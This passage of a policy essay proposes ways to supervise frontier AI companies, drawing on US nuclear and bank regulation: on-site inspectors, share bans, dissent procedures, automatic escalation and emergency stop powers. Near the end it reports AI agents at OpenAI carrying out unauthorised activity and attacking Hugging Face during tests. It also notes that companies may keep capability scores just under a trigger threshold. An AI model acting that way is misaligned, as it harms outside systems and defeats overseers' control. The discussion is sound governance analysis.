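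Working off site would reduce everyday contact, but there is little evidence for it, partly because the Comptroller's office abandoned its plan to move bank examiners out. In 1977 an NRC study compared five arrangements, from inspectors based in regional offices to inspectors in the control room around the clock. It recommended full-time inspectors at the plant, and rated that arrangement favourably even for objectivity. AI supervisors could read most records remotely, but they would miss the casual remarks that help them decide which records to read. A reasonable compromise would be to keep their desks in a government office and let them visit the company whenever they like.

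Companies learn what an inspector usually checks, and unannounced visits help counter this. The NRC tells resident inspectors to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site inspecting at night, on weekends or on holidays, and to avoid a predictable pattern. A supervisor at an AI company could likewise ask, without warning, for the complete logs of a randomly chosen week.

### Jobs, shares and pay

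A cooling-off period stops supervisors from joining a company they have overseen until some time after they leave the regulator. US law already makes a bank's senior examiner wait a year, and Beim wanted three. The bank studies suggest that hope of a job does not usually make supervisors lenient, so the benefit is probably modest. The drawbacks could be large in AI, because three years away from frontier research would leave a person's skills badly out of date. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. A one-year ban that covered only the companies a person had supervised would keep most of the benefit, especially if the regulator paid part of the person's salary during the wait.

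Rules against owning shares are easier to defend. The NRC forbids its employees to hold certain securities, and a report from the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) includes a case of staff who broke the rule. The NRC also forbids inspectors to recommend contractors to a plant they oversee. AI companies often give their staff shares, so a former employee could supervise a company whose shares make up most of their wealth. They should have to sell or give up the shares before they start supervising, even though this will put some people off the job.

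Higher pay would make a later job in industry less tempting and, more importantly, help fill the posts. The NRC began paying residents above the normal government scale in 1981 and later added bonuses of 10–25% of salary for relocating. It still struggles to recruit, and seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025. AI supervisors would cost far more. At an invented figure of $500,000 each, thirty would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times CAISSI's whole budget. A compulsory fee of $3 million per company would cover this, and the companies could easily afford it. Persuading a legislature to pay officials so much would be harder. High pay would also give supervisors more to lose by annoying a superior if they could not earn as much elsewhere in government.

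### Getting a concern past one's superiors

Since about 1976, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a formal procedure for employees who think the agency is wrong. According to an NRC history, the procedure apparently began after some staff raised technical concerns in public. Employees and contractors can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted, and the agency must evaluate that opinion. The NRC directive encourages staff to raise such views promptly and without fear of reprisal.

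Few NRC staff use the procedure. The NRC (2014) reported that staff filed 28 opinions between 2004 and 2014 and that the agency issued decisions on 24. The agency had about 2,900 employees in 2004, so staff filed roughly one opinion a year per thousand employees. At that rate, thirty AI supervisors would file one about every 35 years. The NRC considered the procedure sound and said most staff would be willing to use it.

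Critics think fear keeps the number down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which 13% of NRC staff in 2015 said they could not report a suspected violation of law for fear of reprisal. More than half thought their colleagues would not use a related process for formally refusing to agree to a decision. In January 2018 the agency circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes for many years. According to Utility Dive, the study included surveys of people who had used the differing-opinion procedure. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, treats it as evidence that staff were afraid to speak. Lochbaum's organisation often criticises the NRC, but Pedersen had no obvious reason to make her own programmes look bad.

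A protected route for dissent is still worth having, since it has little downside and may matter a great deal in a rare, serious dispute. It cannot be the main protection, because using it openly sets one employee against the agency. Anonymity would not help much, since everyone in a team of six would guess who had objected. The route would have done nothing at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors had no disagreement to report.

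Recording ordinary disagreements takes less courage. An AI regulator could copy the three Reserve Banks that made managers explain in writing why they disagreed with an examiner. The form takes a few minutes to fill in, and the examiner does not have to accuse anyone. The main danger is that supervisors and managers settle their differences before writing anything down, so the supervisor should record a view before discussing it with the manager. Fewer layers of management would also leave fewer points at which a concern could be dropped, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends reducing them at the NRC.

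With deadlines, escalating a serious finding need not depend on a supervisor's courage. For example, any serious finding still open after 90 days could go automatically to the head of the agency, with the company's reply attached. The supervisor would not have chosen to escalate it, so the company would have less reason to take offence, and the supervisor's boss could not delay it by waiting. Officials spent nearly seven months drafting an enforcement agreement for Silicon Valley Bank. Under this rule, the matter would have reached the head of the agency at least twice in that time. The head of the agency could still decide to do nothing, but would know about the finding.

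Automatic escalation may also hide important findings. If thirty supervisors each opened ten findings a year and a third were still open after 90 days, the agency head would receive about two a week, which is manageable. But supervisors might start writing up trivial faults to protect themselves, and the agency head could then miss an important finding, such as the only one of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 that concerned interest rates.

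Limiting the deadline to serious findings would solve that problem but bring back the one at Davis-Besse, where people classed the warning signs as minor. The NRC still tells inspectors and their managers not to track minor findings or look for trends in them. It leaves this mostly to the plants, although inspectors may include minor findings in a twice-yearly review. It would be better to log minor concerns without escalating them and have specialists outside the team regularly search the log for patterns. With AI tools, this search would take much less work than it did in 2000.

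Someone outside the agency should also recheck a random sample of closed cases, including those in which a supervisor decided not to act. Investigators usually look closely at a supervisor's decisions only after a disaster, when hindsight makes every warning look obvious. Regular checks would make it more likely that someone traces a missed problem to the person who let it go. In the earlier model of escalation, this sharply lowers how certain a supervisor must be before speaking up. Rechecking 60 cases a year, at two weeks each, would take two or three full-time staff. The Gujarat audits suggest, but do not prove, that rechecks improve honesty. The reviewers would need access to company secrets, and should judge a decision only by what the supervisor could have known at the time.

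### Access and money the company does not control

A supervisor with a legal right of access does not have to stay on good terms with the company to get in. NRC inspectors have this right, and plants must give the agency complete and accurate information. In 2003 the NRC proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two plant owners that had failed to do so. Fines that small would not deter a frontier AI company, so an AI regulator would need much larger ones. GAO also warned the NRC not to rely too much on plants' duty to provide complete and accurate information. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the reactor lid in 2000, although they had not finished, and the NRC's resident inspectors had no plan to check it themselves.

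A legal right of access cannot make engineers volunteer their worries to a supervisor. The law could protect employees who talk to a supervisor and bar the company from asking what they said. These rules would cost little money, though companies would reasonably want penalties for supervisors who leaked what they heard.

Companies can pay for supervision without controlling it, as nuclear plants do. In 2004, fees covered about $546 million of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $626 million budget, but the agency set the fees and chose the inspectors, so a plant could not replace a strict one. The same approach would suit AI better than letting each company hire its own auditor.

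Compulsory fees don't remove all of a company's influence over its regulator. The NRC recently let fuel plants with a single resident inspector go ten working days without an inspector on site, up from six. According to its manual, the change will reduce travel and save on fees. That may be reasonable, but companies billed for a regulator's costs will constantly raise them with the regulator, while the public has no similar reason to ask for more inspections.

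### Supervisors who are too tough

A supervisor can also do harm by treating a company unfairly. An unnecessary delay to a release costs money and may keep a useful product from people who need it. If such delays are common, companies will start telling supervisors as little as the law allows. The NRC defines objectivity as being "free from both partiality and antagonism", and its senior managers must ask the plants they visit for their opinion of the agency's work. Managers have to check whether a complaint is justified before acting on it.

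Asking companies for complaints helps a regulator find supervisors who are bullies or incompetent, but it also lets companies influence how supervisors' bosses see them. Because companies complain only about harshness, a regulator that listens only to them will gradually favour supervisors who cause no trouble. An appeals process has the same bias. This is another reason to recheck closed cases, where reviewers can find the lenient mistakes that no company will report. Without such checks, a company's right to appeal could easily weaken supervision overall.

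### Who can order a stop?

Protecting a supervisor's judgment is wasted effort if a well-founded concern reaches someone who cannot or will not act on it. The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI can warn and publish but cannot halt anything. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a dangerous model. The secretary has the authority to make such a costly decision, but may hear of the problem late, has many other responsibilities, and serves a president who may want the release to go ahead.

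Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose giving the power to an independent team inside each company. A pooled fund would pay the team, and the person who held the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could halt a short, published list of actions:

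- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

In an emergency the team could impose a brief stop, which only the independent body could extend. The company could appeal quickly, and anyone who overruled a stop would have to publish their name and reasons. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some interest in seeing it adopted.

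The emergency stop is the most useful part, because a supervisor can impose it before anyone is certain of the danger. The time lost to mistaken stops is also limited. If each of thirty supervisors wrongly ordered one three-day stop every three years, each company would lose about six days a year. That delay would matter in a close race, but it is small compared with the harm from a serious accident. To discourage careless use, the regulator could require a second supervisor to agree.

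A brief stop only helps if someone uses the time to investigate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four days after OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026. A three-day stop at that point would probably have only delayed the attack, unless investigators had worked out what the agents were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor who orders a stop should therefore also be able to set questions that the company must answer before it restarts.

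Some stops could be automatic. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests tightening controls on a model as soon as its results on a test of dangerous capabilities cross a threshold declared in advance. This would work even if every official were timid. But a company facing a single threshold has a reason to keep its results just below it, so Mehta would combine such triggers with requirements that rise gradually. Automatic triggers also cover only what someone has thought to measure. For example, nobody had set a limit on how often Davis-Besse could clean its air coolers.

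Officials may also have a power and not use it. By 2004, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, Peach Bottom, after finding control-room staff asleep there in 1987. Rarely ordering a shutdown can be a good sign, since plants may fix problems to avoid being closed. At Davis-Besse, though, the agency drafted a shutdown order and then agreed to a later shutdown date instead of issuing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor used many of its powers over several years but never the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

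Companies could sign a contract giving supervisors the power to stop work without waiting for Congress, but it would bind only the companies that signed. A company facing a stop that might set its work back by years could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and think the arrangement would eventually need a law. Such a law could let senior supervisors order a stop of a few days and leave longer stops to the Commerce Secretary. It could also require the Secretary to send Congress a written explanation for letting a stop lapse, so that doing nothing would no longer be the easiest choice.
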